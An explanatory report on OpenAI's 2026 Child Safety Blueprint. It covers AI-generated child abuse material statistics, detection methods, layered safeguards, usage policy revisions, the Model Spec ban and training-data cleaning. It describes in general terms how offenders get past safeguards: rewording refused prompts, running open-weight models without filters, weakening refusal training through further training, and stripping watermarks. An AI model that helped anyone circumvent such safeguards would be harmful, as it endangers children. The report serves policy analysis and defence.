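# Safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material in OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint

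## What is the Child Safety Blueprint, and what problem does it address?

The Child Safety Blueprint is an eleven-page policy paper on how to keep people from using generative AI (models that produce text, images or video on request) to sexually exploit children. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it on April 8, 2026, under the title *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, along with a short announcement, *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*. Most of the paper concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other content that depicts the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered, wholly or partly, with generative AI.

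OpenAI wrote the paper for an American audience, mainly state legislatures and providers, which are companies that run online or AI services and may have to report CSAM found on them. OpenAI took comments from the child-protection non-profit Thorn, the Attorney General Alliance, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives those reports. NCMEC and the Attorney General Alliance also supplied supportive statements.

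The recommendations fall into three priority areas: state law, reporting, and safety by design, which means building protections into a product from the start. OpenAI wants state legislatures to include AI-generated and digitally altered material in their CSAM statutes, to make deliberate attempts punishable even when a safeguard blocks the output, and to protect companies that search for CSAM or test their systems in good faith. It wants providers to send fuller and better-organised reports so that investigators can quickly see who did what, where and when. For safety by design, it recommends five safeguards for AI systems, from detecting suspicious requests to human review.

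This report covers the safety-by-design safeguards, which were the least settled part of the blueprint when it came out. By August 2025, 45 states had laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count by the advocacy group Enough Abuse that OpenAI cites. But criminal laws mostly apply after someone has made the material or tried to, and whether a model produces the image in the first place depends on how its developer built it.

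### What people make, and whom it harms

The misuse takes three main forms. The first is wholly synthetic imagery, which people request from an image or video model. The second starts from imagery of a real child. "Nudify" apps, for example, turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and the user is often a classmate of the child. Offenders also feed existing abuse imagery into AI tools to make new imagery of the same victim. The third form is text. A language model can help an adult write messages that win a child's trust before abuse (grooming), and it can write sexual stories or role-play about children. Counts of images and videos exclude this text, which is one reason they understate the problem.

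AI-generated CSAM has real victims when it is made by altering photographs of children. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. Some offenders use fabricated images for sextortion, or blackmail with sexual pictures. NCMEC has seen cases where a child refused to send a nude image, so the offender generated one and threatened the child with it.

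The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, noted in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) that realistic AI videos, too, often include real and recognisable children. Someone whose abuse was photographed years ago is violated again when their face appears in a new video.

The hardest case is an image that depicts no identifiable child, where much of the harm comes from its effect on investigations. A police officer who sees a realistic picture has to find out whether there is a child to rescue, and Desmarais (2026) reported in *Infinite violations* that investigators find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic content from real photographs. They may search for a child who doesn't exist or dismiss a real child as computer-generated. Their time is scarce. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* covers 21.3 million reports,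 of which NCMEC staff escalated about 53,000, or roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Convincing fakes make these urgent cases harder to find.

Since October 2023, NCMEC's report form has let providers mark a file as AI-generated, so they could take over some of this sorting, but they have rarely done so. From January 2023 to December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while providers had marked just over 11,000. Some providers may not know where a file came from, but the size of the gap suggests that many aren't checking.

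### How much there is

Press coverage of the blueprint's launch quoted an IWF figure of 8,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first half of 2025, up 14%. The number is nearly right, but both the unit and the period look wrong. In IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), published two weeks before the launch, the foundation counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in all of 2025, up 14%. It counted far fewer reports: 491 contained realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). For the first half of 2025, IWF (2025) counted 210 webpages, each of which can hold many images or videos.

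There was also a large shift towards video within the 14% rise. A rise of 14% to 8,029 implies about 7,040 files in 2024. Only 13 of those were videos, whereas IWF analysts found 3,440 AI videos in 2025. If the IWF used the same definitions in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, and video accounts for all of the growth. The 260-fold increase reported in IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) refers to videos alone.

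The IWF's count of AI-generated still images has since risen again. In October 2026 the foundation announced that it had found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. This is the IWF's newest count and the best replacement for the one quoted at launch, but it covers only images, so it cannot be compared directly with the 8,029. Like all the foundation's figures, it includes only what its analysts found, and the amount they missed is unknown.

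NCMEC's numbers are much larger because it counts reports made to the CyberTipline, a system it has run since 1998. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline once they become aware of them, and the public can also submit reports. NCMEC recorded 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 reports break down as follows.

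| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI used to engage with or alter a CSAM file, no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Attempt to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through chat | more than 3,000 |
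| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 200,000 |

About half of the reports contain no useful information about how anyone used AI. Reports of people generating or possessing the material, which are closest to what most readers would imagine, make up one of the smallest categories.

The NCMEC annual report and an earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* give a much higher figure for 2025, 1.5 million reports. Of these, 1.1 million came from a single company, Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible CSAM in datasets for training AI models. Its reports contained nothing about an offender or a victim that police could act on. With the Amazon reports, the 2025 total is about 22 times that of 2024; without them, it is about six times. Sixfold growth is still alarming, but casual comparisons between years are risky when one company's reporting practice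 can change the total this much. Just over 300 companies sent CyberTipline reports in 2025, and five of those companies sent more than three quarters of the reports.

Counts of reports, files and victims can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A report is one submission, which may contain a single picture, hundreds of pictures, or only a chat log. The IWF's 2025 figures average about 16 files per report. The number of files doesn't show how many children are depicted either. NCMEC has received imagery of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years because offenders keep sharing it. AI makes counting children harder still, since one person can quickly generate many pictures of the same child, real or invented. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* therefore warns that its figures on the children depicted may not correspond to separate individuals.

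Children's own reports come closer to a count of victims. In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, there were 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes will have been made with ordinary photo editing, and many children presumably never report.

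### How software finds it

Companies have two basic ways to find CSAM automatically, and generative AI weakens the more reliable one.

Hash matching finds copies of CSAM that people have already verified. When a user uploads a picture, the service computes a short string of characters from the file, called a hash, and checks it against a list of hashes of verified CSAM. If the hash is on the list, the picture is known CSAM. Some kinds of hash change completely if a single byte of the file changes. Others, known as perceptual hashes, stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so they also catch inexact copies. The method makes few mistakes because NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before its hash goes on the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, they were sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 providers.

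Hash matching works well against CSAM because so much of it consists of copies. Of the 29.4 million images that providers reported to NCMEC in 2025, only 13.9 million were unique, as were only 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos. But a newly generated image has no hash on any list yet, so only a classifier or a person can recognise it. Such material is called novel CSAM. Photographs of new abuse have always been novel in this sense, but a generative model can produce novel material in any quantity.

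A classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as CSAM. The company picks a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it. Unlike a hash list, a classifier can detect an image that nobody has seen before, but it will sometimes be wrong. Two numbers describe how often this happens. Recall is the share of violating items that the safeguard catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that actually violate the rule.

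Suppose users upload 10,000 images, of which 100 are CSAM. The classifier flags 120 images, and 90 of these are CSAM. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and it has missed 10 CSAM images. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and it has wrongly flagged 30 images. A lower threshold would catch some of the 10 missed images but also produce more false alarms, and a higher threshold would do the opposite.

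Precision also depends on how rare the material is. If users uploaded a million images instead of 10,000, still with 100 that are CSAM, the same classifier at the same threshold would still have 90% recall. But it wrongly flagged 30 of the 9,900 innocent images before, about 0.3%, and at that rate it would now wrongly flag about 3,030. Only 90 of some 3,120 flagged images would be CSAM, so precision would drop from 75% to about 3%. A company that reported every flag automatically would send NCMEC about 34 innocent images for each CSAM image.

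## What does the blueprint ask AI developers to build?

OpenAI puts its safety-by-design recommendations in Priority Area Three, the last and shortest of the blueprint's three parts. The five recommendations and OpenAI's reasons for them total fewer than 200 words, so a developer who wants to follow them has to work out most of the detail alone. OpenAI addresses two to "AI systems", which in practice means the companies running them, and two to "providers", a broader group that includes a social network with no model of its own that receives pictures made with other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't specify who should carry out the remaining recommendation, on human oversight.

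A hypothetical case helps show how the five work together. A man has an account with a chatbot that can edit pictures. He uploads an ordinary holiday photograph of a neighbour's daughter and asks for a sexualised version.

### From the first request to the report

OpenAI starts with attempt and intent detection. It says AI systems should detect and respond to high-risk prompts and to patterns of behaviour that suggest someone is trying to exploit a child. A system can assess a prompt before the model generates anything, and the man's request is blatant enough to be caught at that point. A pattern takes several requests to appear. OpenAI's examples are repeated probing and gradual rewording meant to get past a safeguard, and a developer that checks each message in isolation would miss both.

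This recommendation doesn't mention uploaded files or finished images, and hash matching doesn't appear anywhere in Priority Area Three. OpenAI mentions hashes only under reporting, as something for providers to send to NCMEC. The omission is surprising because, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company uses hash matching to find known CSAM and runs a classifier from Thorn on what its users upload. On a charitable reading, such checks fall under the "technical safeguards" that OpenAI mentions when it introduces the five recommendations, but a company could follow the wording of all five without ever scanning an upload.

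The blueprint also asks for refusal and intervention controls. Systems should refuse every prohibited request and add "friction, throttling, escalation" when someone's behaviour indicates exploitative intent. OpenAI doesn't define these terms, but friction usually means a warning or an extra step before the user can continue. Throttling limits how quickly someone can make requests, and escalation passes the case to a person or team that can take stronger action. For example, a user who keeps rewording a refused request might first get a warning, then be slowed down, and then be reported to the service's child-safety staff. The list doesn't include account bans, although OpenAI bans people who do this on its own services.

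Without the other controls, a user whose request is refused could keep trying. Suppose a safeguard wrongly lets through one attempt in 100 and the attempts are independent. Someone who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 5% if the service stops them after five. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each refusal, and this makes stopping them early even more valuable.

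Human oversight means that a person reviews what the software flags before the company acts on it. OpenAI recommends it for "high-confidence or high-impact cases", to classify them more accurately and make sure the company escalates responsibly. In the invented case, a reviewer opens the flagged conversation, sees the photograph and the repeated requests, and decides to report the man to NCMEC. If the software had instead flagged a parent's question about a child's rash, the reviewer would have closed the case.

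"High-confidence" is an odd word here. A classifier is least likely to be wrong when its score is very high, so human review should improve accuracy more in borderline cases. The wording makes more sense alongside Priority Area Two, where OpenAI asks providers to have people review signals before escalating or reporting them. On that reading, a person looks at everything before it reaches NCMEC. In the earlier example of a million uploads, careful reviewers could have kept about 3,030 innocent images out of NCMEC's queue.

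The large number of reports Amazon made about its training data in 2025 is the best real example of what happens otherwise. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (January 2026) that the company had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches with known CSAM, and that a spokesperson acknowledged this produced a high percentage of false positives. Given the volume, Pfefferkorn thinks the reports probably went out without human review.

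Human review has a limit that the blueprint doesn't mention. At OpenAI, experts look at a conversation only when a classifier has flagged it. This is sensible because it protects privacy and spares reviewers from seeing more disturbing material than they need to. But reviewers can then only correct false alarms, not find what the classifier missed. Human review therefore raises precision, but it can raise recall only indirectly, by letting a company lower the threshold for flagging and have people sort through the extra flags.

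The fourth recommendation is a standard label for synthetic content, which providers would attach, "where feasible", to the material and signals in a case. There are three options:

- generative AI confirmed, or high confidence that it was used
- generative AI suspected
- unknown

OpenAI wants the labels to help investigators prioritize cases and to show trends. Suppose the man, after being refused, uploads a fake that another app made from the same photograph. If the file contains data naming the app, the reviewer can choose "confirmed". If the image only looks artificial, "suspected" is the accurate label.

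The scheme has no option for real photographs, so a reviewer would have to label the original holiday photograph "unknown". OpenAI may have left the option out because a company can seldom prove that a picture is genuine. But the most urgent information a label could give the police may be that a photograph is probably real, and under this scheme such a photograph would get the same label as an image nobody had checked.

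The labels would also solve only part of the problem with today's reporting form, which has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn explains that companies tick it for an AI-made picture, for a text prompt asking for one, for known CSAM that someone uploaded with a prompt, and for known CSAM in training data. Amazon ticked it on all 380,000 reports it filed in the first half of 2025, and by its own account none of them concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the reports ticked in that period therefore involved no AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI's labels would record how sure a company is about where a file came from, but not what part AI played. In the invented case, the crucial fact is that the man asked a model to alter a real child's photograph. The prompt would show this, and under Priority Area Two OpenAI asks providers to include it in their reports.

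The last of the five is continuous monitoring and iteration. The blueprint asks providers to keep evaluating new patterns of misuse and adapt their safeguards, with feedback from trusted partners where appropriate. This work covers all users and continues after any one case is closed. Staff reviewing the man's conversation might notice that the detector had missed two of his rewordings and that other accounts had tried something similar, and they would update the detector. NCMEC might tell the company that its report lacked something investigators needed, and the company would include it in future reports.

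### Why several layers

OpenAI describes strong safety as a layered approach rather than a single control. The simplest reason for layering is that every safeguard sometimes fails, and a second can catch some of what the first misses. The second catches less when both fail on the same requests.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which describes the image generator's safety tests, reports how well checks on prompts and images caught forbidden content. OpenAI ran prompts written to produce many kinds of forbidden images, and in the model's standard mode, 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The prompt check caught 529 of them (77%), the image check caught 598 (87%), and together they caught 658 (96%), leaving 27. If the two checks had failed independently, both would have missed only about 20 of the same images, so some requests were presumably hard for both. Even so,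 the two checks together missed far fewer images than either did alone. These figures cover violent and other forbidden images as well as sexual ones, so they don't give the recall for CSAM.

Layers of safeguards need to be tested together as well as separately, because their failures can overlap. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes testing safeguards individually to find the weakness in each and together to see how the whole system behaves. In Priority Area Three, OpenAI makes a general call to evaluate misuse and adapt, but doesn't specifically ask for either kind of test.

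The layers also serve different purposes, so even a perfect refusal mechanism could not replace the others. A refusal stops the man from getting the picture from this chatbot, but he still has the photograph and can take it to another app. Only a report can alert the police to him, and it is useful only if it identifies him and explains what he tried to do. Monitoring protects children whom nobody has targeted yet.

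In their foreword to the blueprint, state attorneys general Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah also argue that a fixed defence is insufficient because offenders keep changing their methods. This is mainly an argument for monitoring, since even several filters may all go out of date together if a company never updates them.

### What lies in the model and what surrounds it

A model-level safeguard is built into the model through its training data or trained behaviour. A system-level safeguard surrounds the model, such as a filter, an account control or human review. OpenAI doesn't use this division in the blueprint, but it is common. The Frontier Model Forum applies it to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's model-level measures include filtering training data and training a model to refuse, and its system-level measures include detecting misuse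 and controlling access.

Sorted this way, nearly everything in Priority Area Three is system-level.

| What OpenAI recommends | When it happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt and intent detection | When a request arrives, and across a series of requests | System |
| Refusal | Before the user receives any output | Model or system |
| Friction, throttling, escalation | After suspicious behaviour | System |
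| Human oversight | After a flag, before the company escalates or reports | System |
| Synthetic-content label | While the company prepares a report | System |
| Monitoring and iteration | All the time, across all users | System, though it may lead to retraining |

Refusal is the exception because a developer can either train the model to decline or put a classifier in front of it that blocks the request. The user may see much the same message either way. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has classifiers in front of the model in both its modes, but OpenAI also trained the slower "thinking" mode to turn bad requests into harmless ones. On the same hostile prompts, 6.7% of the images from thinking mode broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22.0% from standard mode.

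OpenAI's wording allows the refusal to come from either the model itself or the filters around it. A company could therefore follow all five recommendations with a model that would produce CSAM for anyone who reached it without the filters. Few people should be able to do that while the company runs the model on its own servers. But it is normal with an open-weight model, because users can download the parameters and run the model on their own computers, where there is no account to throttle and no reviewer to alert. The download includes only the safeguards in the model itself, and further training can weaken those.

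Other organisations treat the difference as important. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines the charity wrote with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, applies checks on users' inputs and outputs only to closed models, while its measures on training data also cover open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, expects offenders to keep misusing models after release, especially open-weight models that they run themselves. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* therefore calls for action on how developers train and distribute models as well as on how people use them.

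### What OpenAI left out

Training data is probably the most important omission from the blueprint's recommendations to other companies. A model that has learned from abusive images may be able to reproduce them, and Thorn rates careful sourcing and cleaning of data as having significant impact. OpenAI evidently agrees. Two years before the blueprint, OpenAI (2024) promised, alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, to source its datasets responsibly, remove CSAM from them and report any it confirmed. In 2025 OpenAI described this cleaning as a first step that keeps a model from learning to produce such material.

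OpenAI's five recommendations leave out the training stage, except where a developer chooses to train its model to refuse. OpenAI may have meant Priority Area Three to cover only what happens once people are using a product, since the area's stated objective is to interrupt attempts at exploitation. That would be a narrow meaning of "safety by design". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes layered defence as combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

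OpenAI also makes no recommendations about releasing models, such as when a developer should publish a model's weights or what it should check beforehand. Thorn recommends assessing a model before giving anyone access and then widening access in phases. It also recommends red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, throughout development. In Priority Area One, OpenAI asks states to protect companies that do red teaming in good faith, but it never recommends that companies do it.

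OpenAI also doesn't ask for watermarks, which are hidden signals in an image that identify the tool it came from. This makes the synthetic-content label harder to apply accurately, because a provider that receives an unmarked picture has to judge its origin from appearance. A watermark or signed metadata can identify the origin of images from tools that use them. Thorn wants such markers in every image or video by default, and wants hotlines and the police to have any tools needed to read them. It also warns that offenders may try to remove them, so a missing mark wouldn't prove that a picture was real. OpenAI itself already adds both metadata and an invisible watermark to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0, whose system card it published 13 days after the blueprint.

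The blueprint sets no targets for recall or precision. A company that catches 60% of attempts and one that catches 99% could both say that they detect attempts, and OpenAI gives no score at which a case becomes "high-confidence". OpenAI could reasonably avoid setting a single number, because products differ in what users can do with them, and a threshold that suits an image generator may be wrong for a homework helper. But it could still ask each company to measure its own error rates and publish them. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers who use its services, recommends regular testing and measurement for higher-risk products, but it sets no numerical targets and doesn't ask developers to publish their results.

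The blueprint also sets no deadline for putting the safeguards in place. OpenAI says providers should monitor misuse "continuously" and calls periodic evaluation essential, but doesn't specify how often to evaluate. The 2024 commitments were firmer on timing, since OpenAI and the other companies agreed to release progress updates every year.

The blueprint also doesn't make clear who would check any of this. It mentions auditing only in Priority Area Two, where OpenAI asks providers to use "audited AI systems" to find signs of exploitation. It doesn't say who should audit them, against what standard, or who would see the results. "Audited" could mean reviewed by the developer's own staff or inspected by outsiders. Thorn's (2026) checklist for AI developers is more specific and includes independent safety audits and published safety benchmarks. Jackson and Brown seem to have had a similar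 concern. They welcomed the blueprint, but added that the strength of any voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and whether the industry is willing to be held accountable for them.

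## What do OpenAI's usage rules forbid, and how have they changed?

The blueprint lists "policy enforcement" as one layer of a safe system, but OpenAI's rules for users are in other documents. Those rules already banned sexualising children when the blueprint came out. OpenAI rewrote that part of the rules in October 2026, mainly to spell out what it already covered.

The two most important documents are OpenAI's usage policies and its Model Spec. The usage policies set out what people may do with OpenAI's services, and they also bind developers, the outside companies and programmers who build apps on OpenAI's models. The Model Spec describes how the models themselves should behave.

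### The "updated guidelines" for teenagers

Press coverage of the launch made it easy to confuse these documents with the blueprint. TechCrunch's report, which BusinessGhana republished, said the blueprint builds on earlier initiatives, including "updated guidelines for interactions with users under 18". These guidelines are separate from both the blueprint and OpenAI's rules against AI-generated CSAM. According to the report, they cover inappropriate content, encouragement of self-harm, and advice that helps young people hide unsafe behaviour from their caregivers. That description closely matches the Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added to the Model Spec on December 18, 2025, almost four months before the blueprint.

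The principles cover how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults, and set clear expectations. The model should take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) are stricter on some of these. The model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with a teenager, or in any effort to conceal harm.

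ChatGPT can apply these principles only if it has information indicating that the user is a teenager. In December 2025, OpenAI relied on the age people gave at sign-up and on parental controls, and had begun to introduce a model that predicts a user's age. If the prediction was uncertain, the user would get the teen protections by default and could remove them by proving their age. The system can then instruct ChatGPT to follow the principles in that conversation, according to the copy of the December Model Spec on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers.

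OpenAI extended the principles in August 2026, when it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should now also avoid using romantic language with these users, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings.

The Under-18 Principles protect teenagers who are talking to ChatGPT. They don't apply to the man in the earlier example, who wants a sexualised picture of his neighbour's daughter, because he is an adult. They could still help some victims. Someone grooming a child often wants the child to keep it secret, and a chatbot that refuses to help the child do so and suggests talking to a trusted adult might interrupt the abuse.

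### What the usage policies forbid

The usage policies apply to users of every age. The October 29, 2025 version was in force when the blueprint came out. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) put all its rules about minors in a single list of eight bans. The first two covered CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and grooming. The other six concerned age-inappropriate content, unhealthy dieting or exercise, body shaming, dangerous challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and access to age-restricted goods. OpenAI had already published the same eight items in its September 2025 post on child exploitation.

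An earlier version of OpenAI's rules grouped together two problems that call for different safeguards. Someone who generates CSAM may harm a child who has never used ChatGPT, while a diet app that gives a 15-year-old dangerous advice harms its own user. The current version, *Usage policies* (2026), puts child sexual abuse and exploitation under one heading and teens' use of the products under another.

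| | Version of October 2025 | Version of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18 | No causing, helping or encouraging sexual abuse, exploitation or sexualisation of anyone under 18; a separate rule against endangering them |
| CSAM | Listed, including AI-generated CSAM | Same |
| Grooming | Listed | Listed, along with sextortion and similar conduct |
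| Sexualising children | In the general rule only | In the general rule and the list |
| Other support for child sexual abuse | Not listed | Listed |
| Sexual or violent roleplay | In the single list | Under teens' use |
| What OpenAI says it reports to NCMEC | Apparent CSAM and child endangerment | Apparent CSAM and other child sexual abuse conduct |

OpenAI describes the change as a clarification, which is mostly fair. The older wording, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, already banned sexualising children in the section's introduction, and the ban now appears in the list. Sextortion was surely a form of exploitation under the old text too, so naming it mostly helps users and reviewers, who no longer have to work out whether "exploitation" covers it.

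The ban on other support for abuse may go further. Someone could use ChatGPT to help run a forum for offenders without ever asking for anything that sexualises a child. The new wording covers this directly, whereas under the old wording OpenAI would have had to argue that it counted as exploiting a child.

The new text is narrower in one respect because its statement about reporting no longer mentions "child endangerment", a term that could include nonsexual dangers. OpenAI can still choose to report such cases.

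### When the rules changed, and whether the blueprint was the reason

OpenAI's changelog dates the revision to October 21, 2026, and the new text took effect on November 20. The previous version remained in force until then, according to OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026). The changelog has no other entry after October 2025. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that monitors companies' terms, found no substantive change between two copies of the policies compared in late July. The older rules therefore stayed in place for more than seven months after the blueprint.

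OpenAI hasn't publicly linked the revision to the blueprint. The changelog and *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) don't refer to the blueprint, and they mention the child-safety changes only briefly, next to restrictions on training competing models and rules for national security work. OpenAI does credit the blueprint when it sees a connection. On November 16, four days before the new policies took effect, it announced resources for developers and a tool for detecting CSAM, and *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* says that these build on the blueprint.

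The wording doesn't suggest a close link either. Sextortion, the most noticeable addition, doesn't appear in the blueprint. The same staff may well have worked on both documents, but there is no good evidence that one led to the other.

### How the rules apply to one story

A user might ask for a sexual story about a school pupil and a teacher. The pupil is invented, and the user may insist that the story is only fiction.

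A user who asks a model for a sexual story about a minor breaks OpenAI's usage policies even if the model writes nothing. In its September 2025 post, OpenAI treats attempts to coax a model into writing such stories as violations and bans accounts for them. A user who keeps rewording the request to get past a refusal also breaks a separate rule in the current policies against circumventing OpenAI's safeguards.

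OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the model itself an instruction under the heading "Never generate sexual content involving minors". Each instruction in the document has a level of authority, which determines which one the model should follow when two conflict. From highest to lowest, the levels are root rules, OpenAI's system-level instructions, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. The ban on sexual content involving minors is a root rule, so a user can't override it by claiming to be a novelist, and neither can a developer in an app or OpenAI in a system message.

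It is also the only rule in its category. The Model Spec sorts disallowed content into three groups:

- Prohibited content, which the model should never produce. Sexual content involving minors is the only kind.
- Restricted content, such as detailed instructions for making weapons. The model may still translate or summarise such material if the user supplies it.
- Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, which the model may produce in suitable contexts, for example medical or artistic ones.

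OpenAI makes an exception for translating and summarising text that the user provides, reasoning that someone who already has a text gains little from a translation of it. The exception doesn't apply to sexual content involving minors, so the model should refuse to translate or polish such a story even if the user pastes it in. The model should also refuse when people upload CSAM and ask for a description of it, a kind of misuse OpenAI has seen on its own services.

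The Model Spec's example uses almost the same story. In the approved answer, the model declines, mentions that the ban includes scenarios with a pupil and a teacher, and offers to write about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences without sexual detail. The rule also allows sex education and conversations in which people describe abuse they have suffered, as long as the model stays factual and nothing is graphic. Without this exception, a survivor looking for help could get the same refusal as an offender. These details come from the version of October 27, 2025. OpenAI's release notes list two later updates and mention no change to this rule in either.

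Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models must follow the usage policies too. OpenAI's guide for developers also makes them responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law, including laws against child sexual exploitation. Apps aimed at minors may not let anyone create sexually explicit or suggestive content, even about adults. If OpenAI sees an app's users trying to generate or upload CSAM, it notifies the developer. It can ban a developer who lets a persistent pattern continue, even if the developer never wrote a harmful instruction.

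It makes sense to hold the developer responsible because OpenAI often can't see who is using the app, while the developer usually has the user's account and can close it. The Model Spec says a model accessed through a developer can't tell whether there is a separate end user. For the same reason, a new rule in the 2026 policies may help with child safety, although OpenAI doesn't present it that way. Companies now need OpenAI's approval before they give third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary app that uses a model to power its features doesn't need this approval.

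### What a written rule can and can't do

A written rule mainly saves people from having to decide case by case. Reviewers don't have to debate whether fiction counts, and OpenAI can close an account without showing that its owner committed a crime. The difference between breaking the rule and committing a crime matters for sexual stories about minors, because OpenAI bans users for trying to get them but says it reports these cases to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved. Classifiers also need a written rule, because someone has to define the category before a model can learn to recognise it.

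OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing the rules for a model also lets people tell whether its behaviour is intended or a mistake. If ChatGPT wrote the story about the pupil and the teacher, OpenAI would have to admit a failure, because its published rules use nearly the same request as an example of what to refuse.

But a usage policy is unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit a serious crime. It affects such a person only if OpenAI notices what they are doing and acts on it. OpenAI concedes that even the most advanced detection systems "aren't foolproof". It can't notice at all, for example, when someone gets the story from a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b, the text-only open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

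Writing a rule into the Model Spec doesn't ensure that models follow it either. OpenAI calls the Spec a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models currently do, and gives several reasons why they fall short. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Training also can't cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when a request is unfamiliar.

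Lag is a poor excuse for not following a rule that has been in the document since at least October 2025. The last two reasons are more worrying here, because people who want this material have a strong incentive to look for requests that the training didn't cover. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to check models against as much of the document as possible. These tests can reveal that a model has misunderstood a rule, but a few examples can't measure how often it would fail against someone who keeps trying.

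## How can a model be trained not to produce abuse material?

A developer can train a model not to produce sexual content involving minors in two ways. It can keep abuse material out of the training data, which limits what the model is able to produce. It can also train the model to refuse such requests, which changes how the model uses its abilities. Once anyone can download the model, refusal training is much easier to undo than data filtering.

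### Cleaning the training data

Generative models learn from huge collections of text, pictures and video, much of it copied automatically from the public web. In *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Malaysia's The Star, Thorn data scientist David Rust-Smith warned that anyone who copies enough of the internet will copy some CSAM too. Training on CSAM could make a model better at sexualising photographs of real children or inventing new ones, and it also keeps pictures of someone's abuse in circulation.

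Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) lists the steps for cleaning a dataset: hash matching, a classifier for novel CSAM, human review of flagged material, removal, and reporting of verified material. Thorn has a financial interest in recommending these steps because it sells software for them, but they are standard. Classifiers are more necessary for text than for images because anyone can rewrite a story so that it no longer matches a known hash.

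OpenAI also removes child sexual exploitation material, a broader category that usually includes content that sexualises children without meeting the legal definition of CSAM. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, describes using classifiers to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content in training, including sexual content involving minors. "Reduce" is probably more accurate, since no classifier catches all harmful content.

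The best-known failure to clean a dataset came to light in December 2023. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected CSAM entries in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion web links to captioned images that several developers had used to train image generators. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. The true number was probably higher, because Thiel checked only part of the dataset closely. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a new version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 suspect links identified with help from the IWF and other child-protection groups. Removing the links doesn't change models already trained on the old version.

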